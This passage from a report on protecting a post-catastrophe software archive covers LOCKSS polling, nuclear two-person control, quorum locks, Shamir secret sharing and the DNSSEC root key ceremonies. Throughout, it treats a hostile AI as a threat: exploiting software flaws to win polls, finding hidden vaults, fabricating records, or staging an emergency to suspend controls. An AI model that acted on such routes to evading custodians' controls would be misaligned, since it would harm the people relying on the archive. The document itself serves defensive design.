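The wide gap between winning and losing makes an attack difficult. If a poll has ten voters and tolerates a minority of up to three, an attacker needs at least seven votes to make a library replace a good copy with an altered one. If the attacker controls a third of all libraries and voters are sampled at random, this happens in about 2% of polls. In about 42%, the attacker has four to six votes, and using them sets off the alarm. A patient attacker could vote honestly until seven votes came up, but the damaged library's next poll would then repair the copy or raise an alarm unless the attacker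 had at least seven votes again.

An attacker could instead flood the system with new machines until most voters in a sample are malicious. The 2003 design makes this slow. Every vote requires substantial computation. A newcomer recommended by other voters must first cast a correct vote that does not count. After each successful poll, the library drops many of the voters it has just relied on and adds some from a list of institutions that its staff know.

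Speed does not help the attacker much, because a library replaces its copy only after a poll that it called itself. This should help against an AI that works far faster than people. In the simulations, a software flaw gave the attacker immediate control of a third of the computers. Even then, sustained effort raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%.

That result depends on the libraries running several independently written versions of the program. If they all ran the same one, a single flaw could give the attacker every vote. A hostile AI that found flaws in several versions at once could also control far more than a third of the votes.

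LOCKSS works over a network, so custodians of an offline archive could borrow only its method. For example, they could agree on a random number once a year, hash their copies with it on isolated machines, and exchange the results on paper. As with other corrections, they should store any replacement beside the copy that lost the vote. A poll shows only whether copies agree. Comparing independently built versions of a program can reveal some problems that identical copies would share, as a later section explains.

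### Whether more copies can reduce security

Every extra site needs custodians, and adding people can make security worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could weaken security in three ways. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, who might defeat all the other guards. Guards may also make less effort if they expect their colleagues to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organization that feels better protected may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

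Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by examining Sagan's numbers for shirking more closely. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard does the job, two guards are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless.

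Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead of by 15 points. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which version was right, and that a traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but because it was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it cannot show how strong those mechanisms are among real guards.

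Sagan's argument was about guards, so it should be applied to copies with some care. The danger of a traitor carries over fully when the contents are secret, because one dishonest custodian can leak them. If each site has an independent 10% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 19% with two sites and 41% with five. Losing control of one weapons site may be a catastrophe, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised a similar worry about Pakistan establishing a second nuclear arsenal outside its usual depots.

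The traitor is much less of a problem for contents that are already public. Someone who alters one copy of a compiler leaves the others intact, and a comparison will expose the change. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of alteration, the chance that three or more are altered is about 0.9%, well below the 10% risk with a single copy. A custodian with access to every site, such as a technician who services all the vaults, is a common-cause failure because that one person could alter every copy.

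A custodian may skip an inspection because he or she assumes the other four vaults have good copies. If all five custodians reason this way and the chance of losing each copy rises from 10% to 40%, the chance of losing all five is about 1%, the same as with only two copies that each have a 10% chance of loss.

Overcompensation seems to be a danger too. G-Drive may be an example, if South Korean officials gave up their own copies because they trusted the central one. The equivalent mistake for a recovery archive would be to let ordinary backups lapse because a vault exists. These effects are reasons to check every copy and keep the sites' staff separate, but weak reasons to have fewer copies of public material.

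### Secret sites and public ones

A secret site is harder to attack as long as it stays secret. GovInsider reported that the location of Estonia's data embassy servers in Luxembourg would "remain secret", but Digital Watch names the municipality, Betzdorf. An AI with access to building contracts, electricity bills and travel records might find a hidden vault without anyone's help.

The 2003 LOCKSS design avoids long-term secrets, such as encryption keys, because they tend to leak over time and recovering from a leak is extremely difficult. A vault's location is an even worse secret to depend on, because the owners of a vault in a mine cannot change its location after a leak as they could change a key. Secrecy also makes it more likely that nobody will open the vault when it is needed, since the few people who know where it is may die in the catastrophe and the survivors may never find it.

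Secrecy can also keep out people who would have made a site safer. Before the Daejeon fire, an official refused a fire inspection, saying the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The refusal covered the room that later burned. During the fire, the center asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. Auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the center's own estimate.

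Public sites are easier targets, but keeping more copies can make up for the added risk. If each hidden copy has a 10% chance of being lost and each public copy has a 30% chance, the chance of losing every copy is 1% with two hidden copies and 0.8% with four public ones. This assumes that losses are independent, but a published list of sites would help an attacker strike them all at once. Adding at least one unlisted copy to the public ones would therefore be sensible. If its location leaked, the archive would be no worse off than with another public copy.

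Open-source software needs integrity more than secrecy, so many copies in well-known libraries, with their hashes printed in many places, would give rebuilders more confidence than a few hidden vaults would. An attacker would have to alter most of the copies and the printed hashes.

Dangerous or proprietary contents, such as details of unrepaired security flaws or commercial chip designs, should be in a separate store with few copies, so that the rules for the most sensitive file do not apply to everything else. South Korea's new plan similarly grades data as classified, sensitive or open to decide who may host them, and separately grades systems by how quickly people need them back. Classified data stay in government or public data centers, and the most important systems run at two sites at once. If one of those systems holds classified data, its second site needs to be as closely guarded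 as the first.

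## Two-person control and what nuclear custody teaches

Keeping copies at several sites limits what one dishonest or careless custodian can ruin, but each site still needs a rule for people who enter. The usual rule is two-person control, under which nobody may be alone with a protected item or act on it alone. The American armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons and to the keys for secret communications. Their published rules and inquiries show how it should work and how custody can fail in spite of it. These documents cover weapons and codes, so they apply to archives only by analogy.

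### What the rule requires

The US government's definition of *two-person control*, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, requires at least two authorized people to keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must know the security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand.

A related rule applies to places. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* defines such a zone as a space that, when staffed, must contain at least two cleared people who stay within sight of each other. Because the rule applies only when the space is staffed, an archive can meet it without permanent staff by keeping the vault locked and empty and letting people enter only in pairs. This would save a great deal of money, since filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers, and a permanent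 pair would take more than eight.

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) explains how two-person control works in practice. The Air Force replaced it with *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), so some details may have changed. Under the 2013 rules, a violation occurs as soon as a person alone in the zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. Someone who is briefly out of sight, as in the Air Force's example of a lavatory inside the zone, has not broken the rule if nothing there could be tampered with.

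Other provisions prevent people from getting around the rule. The people who control entry must also work in pairs, and they may not serve as the second person for someone inside. Two people who have only interim certification may not form a team. A specialist who does not qualify for a team may enter only with a full team as escort, so the group has at least three people.

The US Army protects its top secret communications keys in a similar way, according to *ATP 6-02.75* (2020). Two people sign for a key, and a witness must be present when someone destroys it. Losing two-person integrity (the Army's term) is a reportable incident in itself. The Army lets people who have not finished their training serve as the second person, as long as they have the right clearance and no login of their own. This makes pairs easier to assemble, but a partner with less training is probably less likely to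 notice a mistake.

### Why two keys are not enough

American missile silos have two launch keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. This ensures that two people act at the same moment, but not that either understands what the other is doing or that anyone keeps watching afterwards. If an archive relied on two keys alone, two custodians could unlock the vault together, and one could leave while the other swapped a reel of film. One custodian could also borrow the other's key.

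*Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, requires two authorized people to be present whenever someone handles the material, so that it is protected while its container is open. To protect the material when nobody is there, the container must have two combination locks, and no one person may know both combinations.

Neither measure helps much if both people are dishonest or if both believe the same forged order. Suppose a forgery has a 10% chance of fooling each custodian. If they judge it independently, it fools both 1% of the time. But if they read the same message and have no other evidence, the chance of fooling both could be close to 10%, and the second custodian adds very little.

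### The layers around the pair

Two-person control is one of several layers of protection. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) combines physical security, personnel rules, procedures and weapon design. It aims to "prevent" accidents and unauthorized use, but defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility, without absolute assurance that they won't happen.

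Personnel reliability programs determine who may join a two-person team. The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* lists criteria that include US citizenship, a security clearance with a new investigation every five years, full qualification for the job, and an official's verification that the person is reliable. Anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections, may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon. An archive could similarly bar the engineers who designed its locks from serving as custodians.

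An exclusion area surrounds the weapons, and anyone inside it who has not gone through the proper controls counts as having unauthorized access. Seals show whether anyone has opened or moved a protected part. Under the 2013 Air Force rules, only two-person teams could install and check seals, and the people who stored unused seals could not install them. This made it harder for someone to break a seal and quietly replace it. If a team found a broken seal, it had to keep control of the system while others investigated, and could reseal the system only after checking that it was sound.

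A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code, so a thief without the code cannot use the weapon. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a US Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) that such hardware matters less than the rules about who holds the codes, and that those rules matter less than the people who carry them out.

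Encrypting an archive would have a similar effect, because a thief could take the film but not read it. This is worthwhile for secret contents but would be a poor choice for published source code, which has no secret to protect and which nobody could read if the key were lost.

The rules can also become outdated. When the Department of Defense reissued its nuclear standards to cover digital threats, an official said they had not substantively changed since 1960, according to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. An archive's rules may have to last at least as long, with far fewer people to notice when they are out of date.

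### The always/never problem

Feaver's testimony describes what he calls the always/never dilemma. The United States needs high assurance that its nuclear weapons will always be available when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and that nobody will ever use one by accident or without authority. Robust communications and trained crews serve the first aim, and authentication of orders and permissive action links serve the second.

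Measures that help with one aim can harm the other. If a president gives lower commanders advance authority to launch, an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a confused or disobedient officer might start a war. Feaver sees no single best solution, because the right balance changes with technology and the political situation.

In archive custody, a failure to open the vault corresponds closely to a failure of "always", and a wrongful opening to a failure of "never". Letting local custodians open a vault without a central order resembles advance authority to launch, because it makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely.

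However, an archive can escape part of the dilemma because the two demands mostly apply to different acts, rather than to a single act like a nuclear launch. Survivors must always be able to read public software, and nobody should ever be able to replace or destroy the known-good copy. Film that people can read but not rewrite does much to meet both demands. The dilemma still applies in full to secret contents and to reconnection, which rebuilt systems may need badly and a hostile AI would want.

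Feaver also warns of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that the commanders may not know about or fully understand. The Air Force discovered some such work-arounds in 2007.

### Six warheads that nobody knew were aboard

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles. All 12 were supposed to be unarmed, but six still had nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that staff at Minot had decided to send a different set of missiles and had updated the movement plan, but not the internal documents that crews worked from each day. The crews therefore collected a set whose warheads were still in place.

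Four groups should have caught this. The crew that opened the storage building was supposed to check every missile first, which should have taken about 45 minutes. It did not check them properly, and another crew was already hitching up the trailer. That crew, the aircraft's ground chief and the flight crew then did not do their own checks as the rules required. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the unarmed ones. The bomber's load sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

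The four checks suffered a common-cause failure, since everyone probably assumed the missiles were unarmed. The Defense Science Board also found confusion about the rules. Checklists required crews to "verify" what each missile carried, but some crews did not think this required a visual check.

Over the years, the bases had made the work easier without adequate review. Crews handling bomber weapons had stopped recording serial numbers and signing for each change of custody, although crews handling warheads for long-range missiles still did both. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. Inspectors missed these changes. Retired General Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

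Bomber and weapons crews typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and had come to treat handling the weapons as an exercise. An archive's custodians would have even less to do. If nobody needs the archive for 30 years, every visit in that time will be an inspection or a drill.

### Three fences and a silenced alarm at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. On July 28 of that year, three trespassers cut through three fences before any guard saw them in person. They defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium but did not get inside.

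The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the equipment had detected the trespassers. Several alarms went off, but one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another failed to notice the trespassers while operating a camera that showed them. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. When guards heard hammering on the wall, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

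Management had made these failures more likely. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards. Both the contractors and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. Guards were supposed to check in person wherever devices were broken, and federal officials believed they could not demand repairs while these checks were in place. Reports to headquarters relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and the site was considered one of the best performers in the complex.

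A later inspector general's report, described in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, found that Y-12 still lacked a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems despite spending over $50 million on upgrades.

An archive in a remote mine might have a similar alarm, but its guards could be hours away. The alarm would then serve mainly to alert custodians to check the contents, and it would be useful only if someone were responsible for responding.

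### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had discovered this by chance when they searched officers' phones in a drug case. The cheating went back as far as November 2011, according to *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The investigation grew to cover 100 officers. The base had roughly 190 missile launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). A review of 88 cases confirmed 79, including officers who had shared or asked for answers and others who had known about the cheating and said nothing.

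The pass mark was 90%, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. Wilson blamed a fear of failure that kept people from admitting and correcting their weaknesses. The final report found that commanders who demanded perfection had also tacitly condoned some of the rule-breaking, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

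Three-quarters of those accused of cheating were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, thought they had probably adopted standards already in place when they arrived. An archive that lasts for decades would face the same problem, because new custodians learn the job from the old ones.

Two-person control works only if each person is willing to report the other. At Malmstrom, dozens of officers who were subject to reliability screening took part in the cheating or kept quiet about it. Their conduct shows that a rule can fail when reporting a colleague seems worse than the offense. It doesn't prove that they would have ignored tampering with a missile, a much more serious matter, and Wilson said the cheating had never put the weapons' safety or security at risk.

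More inspections might not have helped. Wilson listed constant testing and inspection among the causes, and Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reported that a follow-up review three and a half years after the Minot flight had recommended inspecting bomber and missile units less often. Inspections at Minot covered too little, and people at Malmstrom were tested so relentlessly that they learned to hide mistakes. This suggests that an archive should do a few thorough checks of its real contents and not penalize custodians who promptly report errors.

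### What an archive can borrow

Several nuclear practices are cheap enough for an archive to copy. The archive equivalents in this table are inferences, and the last column lists what each would still need after a catastrophe.

| Nuclear practice | Archive equivalent | What it needs after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two qualified people in sight of each other | Pairs for every visit to the vault | A second person who understands the task |
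| Reliability screening | Background checks on new custodians | Records and someone to check them |
| Numbered seals | Seals on doors, boxes and reels | A surviving list of the seal numbers |
| Signed changes of custody | A paper log of reel numbers and hashes | The log, and a trustworthy computer to check hashes |
| Permissive action links | Encryption of secret contents | The key, and someone entitled to use it |

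The hardest requirement to meet is that each person can detect a wrong act. Few people watching a technician at a keyboard could tell whether the technician was copying a compiler or altering it. Custodians could make the work easier to monitor by using read-only equipment and by breaking the task into steps a non-expert can follow, such as checking a reel number or confirming that no network cable is attached.

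At Minot, armed and unarmed missiles looked the same from outside and could share a building, and the Defense Science Board recommended separating them. Reels of film also look alike, so an archive should keep known-good material in a different room from training copies and anything unchecked.

### Where nuclear custody is a poor guide

Nuclear custodians belong to a chain of command. The president alone can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons, so the people guarding them know whose order counts, though they must still check that an order is real. After a catastrophe, several governments might claim authority over an archive's custodians, or none might.

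The armed forces can also replace people. When the cheating investigation took officers off duty at Malmstrom, crews from two other bases filled in. An archive that lost half its custodians might have no one to replace them, and survivors could not repeat a government background check.

Another difference is that a nuclear weapon may do its job without ever leaving storage, because its purpose is to deter an attack, while an archive that stays shut through a catastrophe has failed, however well its custodians guarded it.

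Emergency exceptions to two-person control are especially risky for a recovery archive. The 2013 Air Force rules allowed people to depart from two-person control when an emergency immediately threatened lives or a weapon's security, and Army commanders may modify the Army's version in combat. Such exceptions are reasonable for organizations that usually operate in normal conditions. But people would open a recovery archive only in an emergency, so a similar exception could suspend the rule just when it was meant to apply. A hostile AI might also create an emergency to trigger the exception.

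A rule with no exceptions would also be a mistake, because a lone surviving custodian could never lawfully enter the vault. One compromise would let that custodian recruit any competent adult as the second person, but allow the pair only to read and copy. An attacker might supply the recruit, but a recruit who only read and copied could not damage the original. Two-person control could also be limited to the vaults that hold the reference copies, so that a survivor could read a library's copy of public software alone.

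## Dividing access among several custodians

Two-person control stops a custodian from acting alone inside a vault, but it doesn't specify how many people must agree before anyone gets in. A k-of-n quorum rule sets that number by allowing any k of the n custodians to authorize entry together, but no smaller group. Physical locks or mathematical methods can enforce the rule.

### Three keys to one vault

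Until May 20, 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris. According to BIPM's *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)*, the bureau's governing committee strictly supervises access to the cylinder and its six official copies.

The vault has three locks. According to Physics World, the bureau's director, the committee's president and an official of the French Archives, all from different countries, each bring an antique key to the annual inspection. One year, traffic caused by a strike delayed the archivist by an hour, and the others could not open the vault until she arrived.

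Requiring every key is risky in an emergency, although an hour's delay hardly matters for an annual inspection. Suppose an archive has three key holders, each independently available with probability 0.8 and corrupted with probability 0.05. All three would be corrupted in only 1 of 8,000 cases, but at least one would be unavailable 49% of the time.

Locks can enforce a looser rule, such as letting any two of three people open a vault. The vault has three locks, and each person holds the keys to a different pair. Any two people can open all three locks, but one person alone always lacks a key. The number of locks grows quickly for larger groups. Requiring any three of seven people takes 21 locks, with 15 keys for each person, and requiring any five of seven takes 35 locks.

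### Splitting a secret with arithmetic

If the contents are encrypted, custodians can divide the decryption key using secret sharing. If they simply cut the key into pieces, each piece would reveal part of it, and losing one would make the rest useless. Secret sharing avoids both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The 2-of-n version works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line y = 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Each y value is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 17 (arithmetic "modulo 17"). The first three custodians receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14) as their shares. A fourth would receive (4, 0), because 5 + 12 is 17, which leaves no remainder.

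Custodians 1 and 2 find that the line rises by 3 between their points, so they subtract 3 from custodian 1's value of 8 to get the secret, 5. Custodians 1 and 3 find a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

Custodian 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. A secret of 5 would fit a slope of 3, and a secret of 12 would fit a slope of 13, because 25 also leaves 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, even to a hostile AI with unlimited computing power. Most encryption lacks this guarantee, since enough computation would eventually find the key.

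A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime larger than any possible key. Larger quorums need curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

The method alone does not detect a false share. If custodian 2 hands in 12 instead of 11, custodians 1 and 2 will calculate a secret of 4 and have no sign that it is wrong. Adding custodian 3's share shows that a share is false, because the three points do not fit one line, but not which one. A fourth share shows that point 2 is off the line through points 1, 3 and 4. An archive should therefore try to collect more shares than the quorum requires, and keep a hash of the key so that custodians can check the key they rebuild.

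### Choosing a quorum

The following table applies the same illustrative probabilities to seven independent custodians. An archive with a 3-of-7 rule fails to open when fewer than three custodians are available, which has a probability of 0.47%. A wrongful opening requires at least three corrupted custodians.

| Quorum | Failure to open | Wrongful opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.001% | 30% |
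| 2 of 7 | 0.04% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 15% | 0.0006% |
| 6 of 7 | 42% | 0.00001% |
| 7 of 7 | 79% | 0.00000008% |

The best quorum depends on how bad a wrongful opening is compared with a failure to open. If the two are equally bad, and genuine needs and attempted attacks are equally common, requiring three of seven custodians does the least expected harm. Requiring four is better once a wrongful opening is about eight times as bad, and five once it is about 600 times as bad. An archive could therefore require three custodians to read secret chip designs but five to destroy a reference copy or change the rules.

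A high quorum also makes it easier to block access to the archive, which the table doesn't show. A hostile AI might want the archive to stay shut, and it would have to remove or win over only three custodians under a 5-of-7 rule, compared with five under a 3-of-7 rule.

The percentages also exclude common-cause failures, such as a travel ban that strands all seven custodians. If there were a 1% chance of an event that corrupted all of them, raising the quorum from three to five would achieve very little.

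### Who holds the internet's root key

The best-documented working quorum protects the root key of DNSSEC, a security extension to the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that nobody has altered the answer. Those signatures form a chain that starts with the one root key.

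Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the root key. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, and publishes most of its procedures under the older name IANA. The American company Verisign holds the working keys that sign the root's records from day to day, and the root key authenticates those working keys. Nobody may help control both the root key and the working keys.

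The root key is kept inside hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without releasing it unencrypted. They are at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among these roles:

| Role | What the person holds or does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the event and holds a guard key needed for every deposit box | At least 2 per site, possibly shared |
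| Internal witness | Attests that everyone followed the procedure | At least 2 per site, possibly shared |
| Equipment safe controller | Knows the combination to the safe with the signing devices | 2 per site |
| Credentials safe controller | Knows the combination to the safe with the deposit boxes | 2 per site |
| Crypto officer | Holds the key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | 7 per site |
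| Recovery key share holder | Keeps one share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total |

The crypto officers and share holders come from the wider internet community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. They also have no contractual duty to turn up. This helps keep them independent, but it means the operator has to rely on their goodwill.

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets two quorums. Three of a site's seven crypto officers must take part before a device can sign, and five of the seven share holders are needed to rebuild the storage key that encrypts the backups. The difference fits the arithmetic above, since signing has to work every quarter, while rebuilding the storage key should be rare.

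Signing takes at least seven people: the administrator, a witness, a controller for each safe and three officers. PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%. If each of the other four positions has two people who could fill it, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75%. Multiplying 0.38% by 9.75% for each of the four positions gives about one in three million, consistent with PTI's figure. The officers' quorum alone would give only about one in 270, so most of the protection comes from separating the roles.

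The calculation assumes that each officer's dishonesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful for colleagues who share an employer. It also covers only one site. Each site has its own seven officers, so adding a second makes it much less likely that every site will have too few available at once, but it also gives an attacker another group to corrupt. Both sites are in the United States, so one government could close both.

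### What happens at a key ceremony

IANA calls each use of the root key a ceremony and usually holds four a year. A typical one goes as follows:

1. The administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, bringing the safe controllers, who open the two safes.
2. Each officer opens a deposit box with his or her own key and the administrator's guard key, and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag.
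3. In the ceremony room, three officers' cards go into the signing device one at a time to activate it.
4. Staff load Verisign's request and confirm that it is genuine, in some cases by having a Verisign representative read out its hash.
5. The device signs the request, and staff export the result and deactivate the device.
6. Before anyone leaves, staff seal the cards and equipment in new tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

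At least two authorized people must be present whenever either room is in use. Officers and outside witnesses need an escort throughout. Everyone follows a script, and the administrator has to treat any departure from it as an incident. Departures seem to be common even among well-prepared people. A crypto officer wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without a departure.

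People who did not attend the ceremony in Culpeper on November 12, 2026, can check much of what happened. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the script, a copy annotated that day, recordings from three audit cameras, the computer logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. IANA also broadcast the ceremony live. A recovery archive could publish the same kinds of records without revealing secret contents, but a film made after the catastrophe would be weaker evidence because an AI might have fabricated it.

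The ceremony schedule allows for delays and failures. Each ceremony produces signatures for a whole quarter and takes place at least 33 days before that quarter starts. The Culpeper session was due to last four and a half hours, with the next day in reserve. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the ceremonies of April 2020 and February 2021 each covered three quarters, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The operator also has a disaster procedure that permits some departures from the normal controls. An archive's custodians could not sign orders to open it ahead of time, because nobody can decide in advance that a particular order will be justified.

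### The key change of October 2026

On October 11, 2026, the internet switched to a new root key for only the second time. Four days later, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

The change took a moment, after years of preparation. ICANN had postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because many network operators were not ready. It then planned a change every three years but fell behind, which it blames on the pandemic and a move to new signing devices. According to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, a key made in 2023 never entered service because the device model was nearing the end of its life. An archive meant to last decades would probably outlive several generations of such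 devices, so its custodians should be able to rebuild a key from shares without relying on one company's product.

IANA published the replacement key, made in 2024, on January 11, 2025 (*DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*). A computer that updates its trusted keys automatically will accept a new key only if the old key has signed it and the computer has seen it for at least 30 days. An attacker with a bogus key would therefore have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

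The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* show that in August 2026 the custodians also signed separate sets of files for making the key change, delaying it and reversing it. If the new key had caused serious trouble in October, Verisign could have returned to the old one without waiting for three officers to travel to a vault. An archive could do the same for changes to its own keys or rules by having the quorum approve the reversal at the same meeting as the change.

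The old key is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027, after which it can't be brought back into use. IANA plans to start deleting it in April and to generate the next key the day after.

### Lost shares, exposed keys and drills

A 5-of-7 scheme survives the loss of two shares but not three. Losses can build up unnoticed, because nobody needs the shares in an ordinary year. If each share had a 2% chance of being lost every year and nobody replaced any, the chance that fewer than five remained after 30 years would be 69%. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires every share holder to prove possession once a year. If several shares are missing, the operator can also create a new storage key and new shares, but only if it has working devices that still hold the root key. An archive whose only key is divided among its custodians would have no other copy to recover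 from.

Secret sharing protects a key only until someone rebuilds it. The machine that rebuilds the key then holds all of it, and an attacker who has compromised that machine can take the key without the custodians. The root key's routine quorum avoids this because the officers' cards activate a device that already contains the key. For an archive, the nearest equivalent would be a known-good computer that has never been connected to a network, stored with the film and used for nothing else. Other methods have each custodian's device perform part of the decryption, so that no machine ever holds the complete key, but these would need several known-good devices instead of one.

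A quorum also doesn't prevent staff from breaking into the boxes that hold the officers' cards. Under the 2022 procedure, staff force open a safe if its combination is lost, and an officer's deposit box if the officer's key is unavailable. The contents list of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) still includes both operations. They are a sensible precaution against being locked out, but they also mean that the officers' quorum is enforced partly by locks that staff can break. The cards stay in the operator's own building, and IANA publishes the PIN they all share. An administrator, a witness and two safe controllers who were willing to break open three boxes could probably sign without any officer.

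Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of finding four such people is about one in 11,000, compared with one in three million for the full group of seven. The cameras, access logs and broken seals should expose them, but possibly only after they had signed something.

The share holders' quorum is harder to bypass by drilling, because each holder keeps a share elsewhere, in a bank deposit box or similar place. An archive that encrypts its secret contents should likewise keep the shares away from the film. However, at least k custodians, or their shares, must then be able to travel after a catastrophe. If the film holds unencrypted public software, anyone who breaks through the door can bypass the quorum.

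### Renewing shares when custodians change

Custodians turn over quickly. Between August 2022 and November 2025, IANA put new people in ten of the 14 crypto officer positions. When an officer leaves, the operator replaces the lock on the deposit box or moves the new officer to another box. When a safe controller leaves, the operator changes the combination. But under the 2022 procedure, a share holder who leaves can pass the sealed bag to a successor, and the share inside stays the same. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has copied the share, though seals can be defeated.

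Each handover increases the risk that an attacker will collect enough shares to gain access. Suppose that all seven positions in a 5-of-7 scheme change hands every ten years and that one holder in 20 secretly keeps a copy for an attacker. After the third change, four people have held each share, and the chance that the attacker can collect five different shares has risen more than 500-fold, from 0.0006% to about 0.33%.

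Refreshing the shares removes most of this risk without changing the secret. In the earlier example, the custodians held 8, 11 and 14. Suppose custodian 2 leaves, and the others add to the shares the values of a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 4x. The additions are 4, 8 and 12, so the new shares (again keeping only remainders) are 12, 2 and 9. They lie on the line y = 5 + 7x, and any two of them still give the secret, 5. If the former custodian has kept the old share, 11, and combines it with custodian 1's new share, the result is 13 instead of 5. The additions must reach the custodians privately, because anyone who knew an old share and its addition could work out the new share.

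If the custodians refreshed their shares at every change, an attacker would need five shares from the same period, and the risk after three changes would be only about 0.0024%. Everyone still has to destroy their old shares, because a quorum of old shares from the same period can still rebuild the secret. A custodian who misses the refresh is left with a share that doesn't work with the new ones, so it is best to refresh when everyone can be reached.

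The root key's operator can also replace the storage key itself, though all seven share holders must attend. Replacing the key would be less useful for an archive on film that nobody can rewrite, because a new key would protect only new reels and the old key would still decrypt the rest. For such an archive, refreshing the shares is the better routine measure. If the key itself leaks, the custodians would have to make new encrypted reels and destroy the old ones, and they could do nothing about copies the attacker had already made.

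## When the archive may be opened and who decides

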